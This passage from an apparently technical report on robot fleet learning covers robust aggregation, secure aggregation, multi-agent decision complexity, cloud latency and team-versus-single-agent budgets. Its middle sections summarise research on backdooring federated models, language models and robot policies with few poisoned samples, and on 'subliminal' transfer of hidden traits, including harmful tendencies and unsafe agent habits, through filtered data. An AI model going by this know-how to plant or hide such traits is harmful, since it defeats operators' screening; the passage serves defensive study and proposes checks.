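| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than half | 4 |

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) show in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that no rule for combining contributions is robust when half or more of the contributors are bad. Even when fewer are bad, some error is unavoidable. With f bad contributors out of n, the squared distance between the result and the honest average is, in the worst case, at least f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest contributions. That is an eighth of the variance with one bad contributor in ten, and twice the variance with four in ten. They also give the first proof of robustness for MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring contributions and which engineers often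 prefer to Krum.

These guarantees depend on honest contributors being alike. Yin and colleagues assume that every machine draws its examples independently from the same source. Blanchard and colleagues make a similar assumption about honest updates and also require them to be close to the true direction of improvement. Under their formula, if one of ten contributors is bad, the typical error of an honest update must be less than about 21% of the length of the true update. If ten of 100 are bad, the limit falls to about 5%. Robots in different kitchens are unlikely to meet either condition.

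### The robot that met a rare situation

The robot that sent 100 may be the only one whose table is wet. Its large change could be the right response to a condition the other nine haven't encountered yet, but the median is still 1 and Krum still selects a 1. Neither rule has information about why the contribution differs.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this loss of accuracy with 20 contributors learning to recognise handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, the contributors held different data, and none of them was faulty or malicious. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that the models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. A model that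 ignores seven of the ten digits can score 80% only if those digits are also rare in the test data, so overall accuracy can hide most of the loss.

The same differences between contributors also make attackers harder to detect. In another test, 5 of 25 contributors were bad but sent updates that no filter could distinguish from honest ones. Averaging still reached 92.7%, while the median fell to 64.3% and Krum to 37.3%. So when contributors' data differ, a robust rule can do worse than unprotected averaging, even under attack.

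Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which averages contributions in small random groups before applying a robust rule to the group averages. Suppose six robots send 1 and four robots with wet tables send 100. The median is 1, although the mean is 40.6. If the centre pairs the robots at random and takes the median of the five pair averages, the result is 50.5 in about 95% of possible pairings. Bucketing therefore gives a sizeable minority some influence. It doesn't help a single unusual robot, because four of the five pairs would still average 1. It also lets each bad contributor spoil a whole group's average, so one bad robot in ten can corrupt one of the five pair averages.

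Another approach is to limit each contribution instead of discarding it. Centred clipping starts with a guess at the average and pulls any contribution beyond a set distance from that guess back to the limit. With a guess of 1 and a limit of 4, the 100 counts as 5 and the ten robots average 1.4. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, centred clipping matched plain averaging on the rare digits, at 98.8%, and reached 91.5% with the disguised contributors. The wet-table robot can still change the policy gradually over many rounds, but a patient attacker can do the same.

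Agents could also choose policies from suitable peers instead of relying on the centre to find one answer for everyone. In *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025), each agent requests policies from peers that have similar tasks and better results. On 28 simulated navigation tasks, agents that shared in this way failed on 2 on average, compared with 18 for agents that learned alone. A rare skill that averaging might erase would remain available to any agent that needed it. However, the selection depends on the scores that peers report for themselves, so it would need some protection against false reports.

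When a fleet pools raw records, the best response to an outlier is usually to inspect it. An operator can watch the video, see the water and send a second robot to the same table. If the second robot sends a similar change, a broken sensor in the first is probably not the cause.

### Screening contributions that the centre can't read

Secure aggregation rules out most of this inspection. In the ten-robot example, the centre would learn only that the contributions add up to 109. It couldn't take a median, run Krum or find out which robot sent 100. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, point out that the masks protecting each participant's update also prevent anyone from auditing it.

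One compromise between privacy and screening is to add up only verified contributions. Each participant supplies cryptographic evidence that its hidden update meets a public rule, such as a maximum size, and the centre learns nothing else about the update. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can provide this evidence. They require extra computation from every participant, which matters more for a phone or a small robot than for a data centre.

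*Armadillo* (2025), another system that combines secure aggregation with input checks, recommends limiting the size of updates as a low-overhead first defence. These limits block many simple attacks, but the paper acknowledges that more sophisticated ones can evade them. A harmful update can be small, and an update trained on wrong labels is still well-formed.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) evaluates only the combined model. Participants test it on their own data and report how well it works. The server uses those reports to adjust the reputations of the previous round's participants, then favours those with good reputations. This keeps individual updates masked, but one bad round can damage the reputations of honest participants who took part.

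Operators could also add up contributions securely within groups of, say, 20 robots and compare the group totals. Smaller groups make faults easier to locate, but each total then reveals more about its members. A company that owns all its robots can usually avoid this tradeoff by inspecting the records directly. A federation of hospitals or households can't, so it has to accept weaker screening, weaker privacy or both.

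### How little poison can matter

An attacker may try to give a shared model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in chosen circumstances while the model otherwise works normally. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single participant could insert one in a single round of training. Karimireddy and colleagues note that differences between contributors make backdoors easier to hide, since a strange update may reflect rare data. They describe defence against backdoors as an open problem, separate from protecting a model's overall accuracy.

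Enlarging a training set may not protect it from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to insert a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result may not extend to more complicated behaviour. Still, it suggests that operators should consider the number of bad records as well as their share, since a fleet that doubles in size may not be any harder to poison.

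Robot policies have the same weakness. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a small number of poisoned episodes gave SmolVLA a hidden behaviour that made it fail at its tasks when a particular cue appeared but perform normally otherwise. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested backdoors in four robot policies, including π0 and π0.5, with only 1% of the training data poisoned. These policies produce movements in different ways, but all learn from demonstrations.

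One robot is about 1% of a fleet of 96, and in the phone-packing run individual robots supplied between 0.5% and 2.3% of the attempts. A single compromised robot could therefore plausibly poison a fleet, but the robot experiments corrupted a training set directly, and a working fleet has some extra protection. The phone-packing learner, for example, imitated only attempts that an operator had labelled as successes. In a federated fleet, benign differences between sites, such as the calibration mismatch in Duan and colleagues' experiments, would make a poisoned site hard to identify.

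### Subliminal learning

Screening usually assumes that close enough inspection will reveal harmful data. Cloud, Le and colleagues found an exception in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any answer that wasn't in the right format, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

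*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the teacher's number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Cloud and colleagues got similar results with code and written reasoning. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies also became more likely to give harmful answers.

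A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two weights, u and t, which both start at 0, and t determines how much it likes owls. The weights also affect its answers to two number questions:

- Answer A = u + 0.1t
- Answer B = u − 0.1t

An owl-loving teacher has u = 0 and t = 1, so its answers are 0.1 and −0.1. A student that learns to match both answers must end up with u = 0 and t = 1 too. It then likes owls as much as the teacher does, although neither question mentioned them. If the student had a different network, in which t had the opposite effect on each answer, it would end up with t = −1 and dislike owls.

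Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If θ₀ is the shared starting point and the teacher has moved a small distance Δ from it, the teacher's outputs change by roughly JΔ, where J describes how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes a small step of size η to match those outputs moves by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's is

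Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so on average the student moves towards the teacher or stays at the same distance, whatever the training examples are about. The argument applies only to small changes from a shared starting point.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested that limit with small networks. They trained a student only on random noise, to match three of the teacher's outputs that were unrelated to digits. The student still classified 54% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance. When faster training moved the teacher too far from the starting weights it shared with the student, the student's accuracy fell to chance, although the teacher still classified 95% of digits correctly. Combining teachers with different starting weights also eliminated the effect.

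Later studies disagree about how robust subliminal learning is in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared when they trained only a LoRA addition to the weights, but not when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student model answered with wolves 50% of the time when given the same standing instruction as in training, but only 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% originally.

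Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all of a much smaller network. Their results suggest that teacher and student need not share starting weights, though sharing them helps a great deal. Among students that clearly picked up the trait, the typical gain was 35 percentage points when both models were the same, but less than one point when they differed in starting weights and the order of their training data.

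The trait can also persist from model to model. Vo and colleagues trained a chain of ten models, each a fresh copy of the original that learned from its predecessor's numbers. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first teacher to 56% in the next model and 21% in the tenth. They chose two of their three chains because those teachers produced unusually usable data, so the trait might fade faster in other chains. Without the standing instruction used in training, the tenth models never mentioned owls, so a test of their answers that left it out would have missed the trait, though measurements inside the networks still detected it.

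Preferences about actions can spread too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a software agent picked up its teacher's unsafe habit from records that the researchers had filtered to contain only safe actions.

### What this means for fleets of copies

Robots in a fleet usually share starting weights, the condition that most favours subliminal learning. In *Distributed Subliminal Learning*, Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a fleet and used the effect deliberately. One copy of a language model learned to favour cats, another pasta and a third maple trees. Each copy sent the centre only continuations of random number sequences, and a fresh copy trained on all these continuations picked up all three preferences almost in full.

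In a second test, ten copies practised school mathematics problems and again sent only numbers. The shared model's accuracy rose from 10% to 32%, while averaging the copies' weight changes raised it to 11%. So pooling many contributions doesn't necessarily erase what each contributor has learned, and the hidden channel can carry useful skills as well as unwanted habits.

Robots that share weight changes can pass on a bad habit directly, because the weights contain it. Hidden transfer is a greater risk when engineers rely on the content of records to keep a habit out. For example, they might roll back a policy version that grips phones too hard but keep its successful attempts for training. Even if they remove every attempt with a visibly hard grip, the remaining movements came from the faulty version and might carry some of its habit back into the fleet. The same could happen when a general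 policy imitates a specialist descended from the same model.

This inference is untested for robots. The language-model experiments used text or discrete commands, whereas robot policies output continuous movements, and cameras, motors and human corrections add variation that could hide or dilute the signal. A robot's record also combines the policy's choices with the response of real objects. Researchers could test the inference inexpensively by giving one copy of a robot policy a harmless quirk, such as approaching cups from the left, then training another copy on the first copy's records of unrelated tasks and checking whether the quirk appears.

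### Checks available to an operator

Provenance records are the most useful starting point. Each record should identify the robot, policy version, calibration, operator and any later change to its label. Subliminal learning makes the policy version especially important, because engineers can use it to exclude everything a faulty version produced without recognising the fault in each record. Provenance doesn't show that a record is genuine, and a compromised robot can falsify its own provenance details, so the centre should add the details it can supply itself, such as the policy version it sent to the robot.

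Held-out tests measure a contribution by its effect on data that the contributor didn't supply. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server uses a trusted dataset and needs only one honest contributor besides itself. The method can therefore work even when most contributors are bad, unlike the median and Krum. But the trusted data have to represent the honest contributors' situations. *FedGuard* (2025) notes that such defences deteriorate when contributors' data differ greatly. If the test data include no wet tables, the test may penalise a robot that has learned to handle them. Operators should therefore report results for rare situations separately. They also shouldn't expect an ordinary test to reveal a backdoor.

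Limiting each robot's influence reduces the harm from bad contributions that the tests miss. An operator can cap the size of a model change, or the share of training samples that comes from one robot's raw records. In the phone-packing run, sampling every attempt equally would have given the busiest robot nearly five times the influence of the least busy. A limit per robot doesn't help if one person controls many robots, so an operator may also need limits per site or owner.

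Removing a contributor's effect afterwards is harder than deleting its records. Suppose a faulty robot's contribution raises a weight by 1, and the other robots then lower it by 0.8 as they correct the resulting mistakes. Subtracting 1 would leave the weight 0.8 too low. The reliable method is to return to a version saved before the bad contribution and train again without it. Saved versions take up little space, but retraining also requires the good records, which take up far more. A federated centre doesn't have those records, so the honest participants have to repeat their rounds, and some may have left or deleted their data.

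## Dividing decisions between the centre and the agents

Even a fleet with a sound shared policy needs a way to choose each robot's next move. The centre can choose every action, or it can set goals and leave the movements to the robots. The robots can also decide everything among themselves by exchanging messages.

### One warehouse, three arrangements

Suppose ten robots carry boxes from packing tables to a loading bay, and the only route goes through a doorway wide enough for only one robot. At each step, a robot can move in one of four directions or wait.

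If the centre chooses every action, each robot uploads its position and camera images and receives its next move. When robots 3 and 7 are about to reach the doorway together, the centre tells robot 7 to wait. But if robot 3 loses its connection in the doorway, it has no next move, so it stops there and blocks the other nine.

If the centre only sets goals, it sends robot 3 an instruction such as "take box 12 to bay 2", and the robot steers itself. KinetIQ divides the work roughly this way. After losing its connection, robot 3 can still clear the doorway and deliver the box, but it can't report the delivery or receive another job. The centre therefore can't confirm that box 12 arrived. If it reassigns the job too soon, it sends a second robot to look for the same box.

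If the robots decide for themselves, robot 3 announces that it is taking box 12 and will reach the doorway in four seconds, and the others plan around that. There is no central computer to fail. A robot with a broken radio keeps working, but it can't receive the others' claims and must rely on its cameras alone at the doorway.

### The cost of choosing centrally

If ten robots can each take five actions, they have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, or combinations of one action per robot. An eleventh robot would multiply that by five. The number of combinations of observations grows in the same way. Amato therefore describes central execution as less scalable than local execution, but potentially better because every action can depend on all the agents' information.

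The centre rarely has to search all the combinations. If the ten robots are in different aisles, their moves don't affect each other, so the centre can choose one of five actions for each robot separately. It only has to choose jointly for robots near the doorway, and three robots there have 125 joint actions. The amount of computation therefore depends more on how many robots can get in each other's way at once than on the size of the fleet.

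### The cost of choosing locally

Researchers usually model local choice as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents act in a world whose full state they may not be able to see. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and picks an action based only on what it has observed and done so far. The actions together determine, with some randomness, how the world changes and how much reward the team earns. The planner chooses each agent's policy in advance to maximise the team's expected total reward.

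In symbols, the planner looks for policies π₁, …, πₙ that maximise

E[Σₜ R(sₜ, a₁ₜ, …, aₙₜ)], where aᵢₜ = πᵢ(hᵢₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, R is the shared reward, and hᵢₜ is agent i's own history up to that step.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues worked out how hard this is in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). The table compares their results with earlier ones for a single agent. All the results are for plans with fewer steps than the world has states.

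| Problem | Who acts, and on what information | Complexity class | What this means for finding the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent that sees the full state | P-complete | Time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem |
| POMDP | One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, but known methods take exponential time |
| Dec-MDP | Two or more agents that would know the full state if they combined their observations | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method exists |
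| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents that might not know the full state even then | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method exists |

The hardness claim in the last two rows, unlike many others, doesn't depend on an unproven assumption such as P differing from NP, because mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ. Most theorists believe that NEXP also differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If it does, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

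A second agent makes such a difference because the planner can no longer work backwards from the last step. With one agent, it can find the best last action for each possible history, then use the results to plan the step before. With two agents, whether robot 3 should enter the doorway depends on what robot 7 will do, which depends on what robot 7 has observed, and robot 3 doesn't have that information. The planner has to evaluate each robot's choices against the other's entire policy, so it must search through pairs of complete policies.

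The number of policy pairs grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each robot can only go or wait, and can see only whether the doorway is clear or blocked. Over three steps, a robot can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible policies and about 268 million pairs. Over ten steps, each robot has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies.

These results concern finding the best plan in the worst case, but a warehouse owner will normally settle for a good plan. Some teams are also easier to plan for. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the Dec-MDP problem drops to NP-complete if no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe. It becomes P-complete if the team also has a single goal state and all actions have the same cost. Robots at separate packing tables are nearly independent in this way, unlike robots that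 share a doorway.

### What free communication changes

An engineer can treat a team as one agent if its communication is fast, perfect and free of any penalty (see the first section). *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that, without a penalty for communicating, robots that send their whole observations do at least as well as robots that use any code of shorter messages. A robot that receives the whole observation can work out which short message the sender would have chosen, and act exactly as it would have on that message.

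Once every robot has everyone's observations, they all have the same history. A single plan can then assign a joint action to each history, and no robot has to guess what another has seen. This makes it a single-agent problem, which is PSPACE-complete in general and P-complete if the combined observations reveal the full state.

All the conditions matter. If messages aren't free, the general problem is NEXP-complete again. If they are delayed, the robots' histories differ until they arrive, and if they are incomplete, each robot still knows things the others don't. In an earlier version of the complexity paper, from 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give the example of two robots that are pushing a box and may lose pushing time whenever they stop to communicate.

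Free communication doesn't remove the 9,765,625 joint actions either. The proofs measure difficulty relative to the size of the problem's description, which already lists every joint action.

### Training together and acting separately

Central training with local execution, which the first section introduced, avoids most communication during the work. During training, a central critic estimates Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ), the value of a joint action given the full state. If robot 7 waits while robot 3 goes through the doorway, robot 7's cameras show only that it was delayed. The critic's estimate covers both robots, so the value can still be high, and training then makes robot 7 more likely to wait when its cameras show a similar scene.

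A second family of methods splits the team's value into one part per agent. The simplest, VDN, adds the parts together:

Q_total = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

If each robot picks the action with the highest value in its own part, the total is also as high as possible, so neither robot needs to know the other's values. But some tasks don't split this way. Suppose the team earns 1 if exactly one robot enters the doorway and 0 otherwise. Then Q₁(go) + Q₂(wait) and Q₁(wait) + Q₂(go) must each equal 1, so the four terms add up to 2. But Q₁(go) + Q₂(go) and Q₁(wait) + Q₂(wait) must each equal 0, so the same four terms must also add up to 0, which is impossible.

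Engineers also often use parameter sharing, in which all similar agents run the same neural network and every agent's experience helps train it. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) notes that this multiplies the data behind each update by the number of similar agents, which can make training faster and more stable.

Parameter sharing can perform very poorly when the agents' bodies differ. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two kinds of agent, in which a shared policy that doesn't distinguish their actions does exponentially worse as the team grows. When the robots are identical, the problem with sharing parameters is that they all behave the same way.

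### Two copies at a door

Suppose two copies of one policy arrive at opposite sides of a doorway and have the same view. The same weights and the same input give the same output, so each copy goes first with the same probability, p. The attempt succeeds only if exactly one of them goes:

P(success) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that exactly one robot goes is zero if the policy makes them always go or always wait, and it peaks at one half when each goes with probability one half. Further training can't raise it above that. If the robots can keep trying, they need two attempts on average and have a 3% chance of still being stuck after five. That is tolerable when a failed attempt delays the robots by a second, but not when it causes a collision.

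If each robot has a number that the other can read, and the robot with the lower number always goes first, every attempt succeeds. The centre can assign the numbers before work begins, so the robots don't need a connection to it at the doorway.

Robots may not find this solution by trial and error. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) predicts that mass production will create many teams of identical machines, such as self-driving cars. It proves that when such a team uses its best shared strategy, no agent can improve the result by changing alone, though in many cases several agents could by changing together. At the doorway, with p at one half, robot 7 gains nothing by switching to always waiting, because the attempt still succeeds half the time. Success reaches 100% only if robot 3 also switches to always going, so a learning method that adjusts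 one robot at a time would find nothing to improve.

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, tested this as a game in which two simulated agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. The results match the formula:

| Method | Agents take their most probable action | Agents choose at random, using the policy's probabilities |
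|---|---|---|
| Six existing methods | 0% | 50% |
| MAT, in which agents choose in a fixed order | 100% | 100% |
| Diamond Attention, in which agents share random numbers | 100% | 100% |

With MAT, each agent knows the choices of the agents before it, so a larger team needs more rounds. Diamond Attention, which Patil and colleagues propose, needs only one round. At every step, each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, then takes account of agents with higher numbers and ignores those with lower ones. The agent with the highest number therefore ignores all the others and acts as a temporary leader. Ties are unlikely, since by the paper's formula ten robots that each draw a 16-bit number will all have different ones 99.9% of the time.

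Diamond Attention has limits even in this simple game. When Patil and colleagues trained two agents with three possible actions and then added a third agent, the three agents never succeeded, although random guessing would have succeeded 22% of the time. With five agents and five actions, training failed altogether. Random play earns a reward in only 5!/5⁵ = 3.8% of those games, which leaves the agents little to learn from.

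Patil and colleagues also trained teams of four simulated agents to spread out over landmarks or collect food, then ran the same policies with two to eight agents. Performance held up across that range, while two other methods that allow changes in team size got much worse. In the food task, the team did about as well without the random numbers, because agents in different places already had different views. Real robots' views nearly always differ a little too, so deadlocks like the one at the door are probably rarer than the theory suggests.

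In a simulated battle based on the video game StarCraft, Diamond Attention won 83% of the time after training on that battle, while ordinary methods won 100%. It then won 50% of the time in a larger battle that it had never trained on. Without the random numbers, the same network always won the first battle but never the second, so the random numbers lowered performance on the familiar task but made the transfer possible. All these agents could broadcast to the whole team within a single time step, which real radios may not be able to do. The underlying problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical language-model agents with the same view also chose the same target.

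### Actions computed in the cloud

In the 96-robot fleet of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the centre computed each robot's movements from that robot's observations alone. Because each robot also worked at its own table, the centre made no joint choices, and the number of possible joint actions did not matter.

Each request contained about 0.45 MB of images, and the reply was a chunk of 30 movements, enough for one second. About 95% of the operations that sent observations finished within 20 milliseconds, but 83% of those that returned movements took between 200 and 250 milliseconds. Fewer than 1% took longer than a second. The cloud servers processed requests in batches. They started a batch when it was full or its oldest request had waited a set time, so that slow robots didn't hold up the rest.

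The robots could not have requested each movement from the centre, because they made one every 33 milliseconds and a reply usually took much longer. At that rate, the 96 robots would also have uploaded about 10 Gbit/s of images, a third of the link's capacity. With one request per second from each robot, they needed about 0.35 Gbit/s.

Each robot waited for a reply to its own latest images, so delays slowed the work. A robot that moved for a full second and then waited 250 milliseconds would spend a fifth of its time waiting. Objects on a packing table stay where they are, so the delay mainly makes the packing take longer. On a conveyor belt moving at 0.2 metres per second, a box would travel 5 cm while the robot waited and another 20 cm while the robot carried out its movements.

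The link that all 96 robots shared never failed during the run. If it had, the robots would have run out of movements within about a second and stopped, because they had no policy on board. Stopping is usually safe for an arm above a table but less safe for a two-legged robot in mid-stride, and in the warehouse example it could block the doorway.

### Keeping fast control on the robot

A robot that needs new commands ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each cycle. The survey *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) puts the model's computation at 70 to 80 milliseconds and image handling by standard robot software at 6 to 18. That leaves 2 to 24 milliseconds for the trip to the cloud and back.

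Running the model next to the robot avoids sending data to the cloud, but some delay remains. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured about 50 milliseconds for a camera image to reach the computer, 62 for the model to run and 15 for the arm to respond. The robot therefore acted on a view about 127 milliseconds old.

Engineers can hide some of this delay by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. If the old chunk goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, switching between them jerks the arm, and averaging them may steer it into the obstacle. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) addresses this with a method called real-time chunking. By the time a new chunk is ready, the robot has already made the first few movements it covers. The method therefore sets those movements to match the old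 chunk, then generates the rest to follow on smoothly.

The researchers tested this on six tasks with a two-armed robot, adding delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking lost no speed or accuracy. A robot that paused for each reply slowed steadily as the delay grew. Averaging the chunks shook the arms so much that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

Two later studies describe remaining problems. *FutureRTC* (2026) found that the harm from delay came from the policy's outdated view rather than from the overlap, because delay did no harm when the policy received the view from the moment its movements would begin. A robot cannot have that view in advance, so *FutureRTC* predicts it, which adds less than 4 milliseconds of computation. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) warns that if the real delay is longer than the controller's estimate, the robot joins the new chunk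 at the wrong point and its position jumps. A cloud connection with variable delays makes such errors more likely.

Other designs divide the policy itself. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a large model in the cloud responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot turns the response into movements. The whole process takes about 250 milliseconds, but it produces several movements at a time, enough to control the robot 50 times a second.

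*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes further by letting the robot act without ever waiting for the cloud. The cloud model sends numerical summaries of the task, and a small network on the robot combines the latest one it has with the current camera view. In training, the cloud model processes a current image and an older one from the same recording, and the robot's network must produce the correct current movement from either summary. Positions in the older image are unreliable, so the cloud model learns to convey what to do, while the robot's network learns to take positions from its own camera.

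They compared the system with a rival called VLASH, which predicts the robot's state at the moment of action. Both controlled a real arm that picked up and placed objects, with ten trials for each result:

| Added round-trip delay | Peng and colleagues, static task | Peng and colleagues, dynamic task | VLASH, static task | VLASH, dynamic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
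| 400 ms | 90% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| 1,000 ms | 80% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

With so few trials, a difference of 10 or 20 points could easily be chance, but the gap at 1,000 milliseconds is far too large to be chance. The gap was also large in simulation. With delays of up to 40 steps, twice the longest in training, the new system succeeded 73.5% of the time on average, and VLASH less than 2%. A robot with this design might finish a short job after losing its connection, although Peng and colleagues tested only delays.

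A robot can also run its own complete policy and request help only when it needs to. In Wang and colleagues' design for wireless networks, the robot estimates how uncertain it is about its next action. If the uncertainty passes a threshold, it sends a request to a nearby server and slows down, hovers or switches to a cautious policy until the answer arrives. This reduces network traffic, and the same cautious behaviour would be useful if the network failed. The design's weakness is that a robot can choose a wrong action when its estimated uncertainty is low, and it then sends no request.

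The ten warehouse robots would probably work best if the centre assigned boxes and priority numbers and each robot steered itself. Assignments require information from all the robots and can be delayed by a second or two, but a robot avoiding a collision can't wait for the network.

### Specialised robots or one general model

In *Extending robot minds through collective learning*, a 2025 opinion article in *Science Robotics*, University of Cambridge roboticist Amanda Prorok calls the trend towards relying on one large general model unsustainable, whether the model runs in the cloud or on each robot. Prorok instead proposes a "mixture-of-robots", in which robots with different bodies and skills would learn to work together from the start.

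Gardner (2025), writing for Cambridge's computer science department, gives the reasons. Each improvement in a large model requires a disproportionate increase in data, energy and training time. The largest models don't fit on a robot, and they respond too slowly for fast control. Prorok also argues that some skills can be learned only in a group, and that specialists trained together would learn their own limits and when to call on others.

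The argument about speed has weakened, because real-time chunking and policies split between cloud and robot show that a slow model can guide a fast controller. But splitting a policy is itself a step towards the modular design that Prorok wants. The argument about cost is incomplete. Diminishing returns from one large model don't show that several specialists would be cheaper, since each might have to learn the same basic skills. Prorok predicts "superlinear gains", meaning that a team would achieve more than the sum of what its members could achieve alone, but neither the article's abstract nor Gardner's account gives an experiment that measures them. The experiments by Patil and colleagues do support the narrower point that agents need training in coordination, since good copies of one policy can still block each other.

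The main evidence on the other side comes from fleets with shared policies. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the largest fleets produced policies that also worked well on robots outside the fleet. These policies beat human operators controlling the same type of robot on all five tasks, by 16.7 points on average. But each policy handled only one task, so the results support sharing a policy more than using a general model. *Learning While Deploying* is stronger evidence against Prorok's view because its single policy handled eight tasks.

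But the robots in both projects had the same type of body and none needed another's help, so neither project tested the kind of work for which Prorok recommends specialists. A fair test would compare two teams on a job that one robot can't do alone, such as carrying a long table through a doorway. One team would run copies of a general model, and the other would consist of specialists trained together. Both teams would have the same total budget for data and computation.

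## Comparing a team of agents with one agent on the same budget

A test of a team against a single agent needs equal budgets, as does a test of specialists against copies. Most of the evidence on teams and single agents comes from language-model agents, because researchers can run ten copies of a model without buying ten robots. A team usually makes many more calls to the model than one agent does, so on unequal budgets it can win just by using more computation.

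### What to hold equal

Suppose five copies of a model debate a question for three rounds. That takes 15 calls, and in the last two rounds each copy also reads the other four copies' answers, which adds to the cost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens as the debate:

k = KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If r is 0.2, the debate uses as many tokens as 15 + 2 × 20 × 0.2 = 23 separate answers. A fair baseline is therefore one model that answers 23 times and takes a majority vote, a method called self-consistency, rather than a model that answers only once, which is a much weaker baseline.

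Whether debate appears to improve accuracy can depend on what it is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 14 comparisons by Choi and colleagues, in which a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. Counting the five agents' votes before the debate gave 74.7%, so the discussion used extra computation and lowered accuracy by about three points.

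A single agent can also spend its budget thinking longer before it answers. A fair experiment gives both sides the same model, tools and total computation, then lets the single agent use whichever method works best for it.

Equal computation can mean several things. *PACE* lists six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, separate answers and calls to outside tools. Nobody can match all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see the results, and report the others anyway. Unequal budgets can still show that the team's coordination brought no advantage, if the single agent does at least as well while using no more of the chosen resources. Researchers can credit the team with a gain only if the single agent had at least as much of those resources available.

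Accuracy, cost and elapsed time need separate reports, because a team can improve one of them while making another worse.

### How much time a team can save

If a share p of a job can run in parallel, N agents need this fraction of the time that one agent would take:

(1 − p) + p/N

If ten agents share 80% of the work in parallel, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the time one agent would need, a 3.6-fold speed-up. A hundred agents would raise that to 4.8-fold, but no number of agents could make it fivefold, because the remaining fifth of the work takes as long as before.

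The formula leaves out coordination. Suppose each agent adds 1% of the original time for exchanging messages and merging its work with the rest. Ten agents then finish 2.6 times as fast as one. Nine are very slightly faster than ten, and twenty are only 2.3 times as fast as one.

If the owner pays per token, dividing the job adds only the cost of the messages. If the owner has to reserve ten computers until the job is done, ten agents cost 10 × 0.28 = 2.8 times as much as one, because nine of them are idle for most of that time.

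### Why more copies stop helping

Instead of dividing a job, agents can each do all of it and combine their answers. Suppose N copies of a model estimate the cost of a bridge and someone averages the estimates. If each estimate has error variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The table shows the typical error (the standard deviation) when one copy's typical error is €10 million.

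| Copies | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10.0 million | €10.0 million |
| 5 | €4.5 million | €6.6 million |
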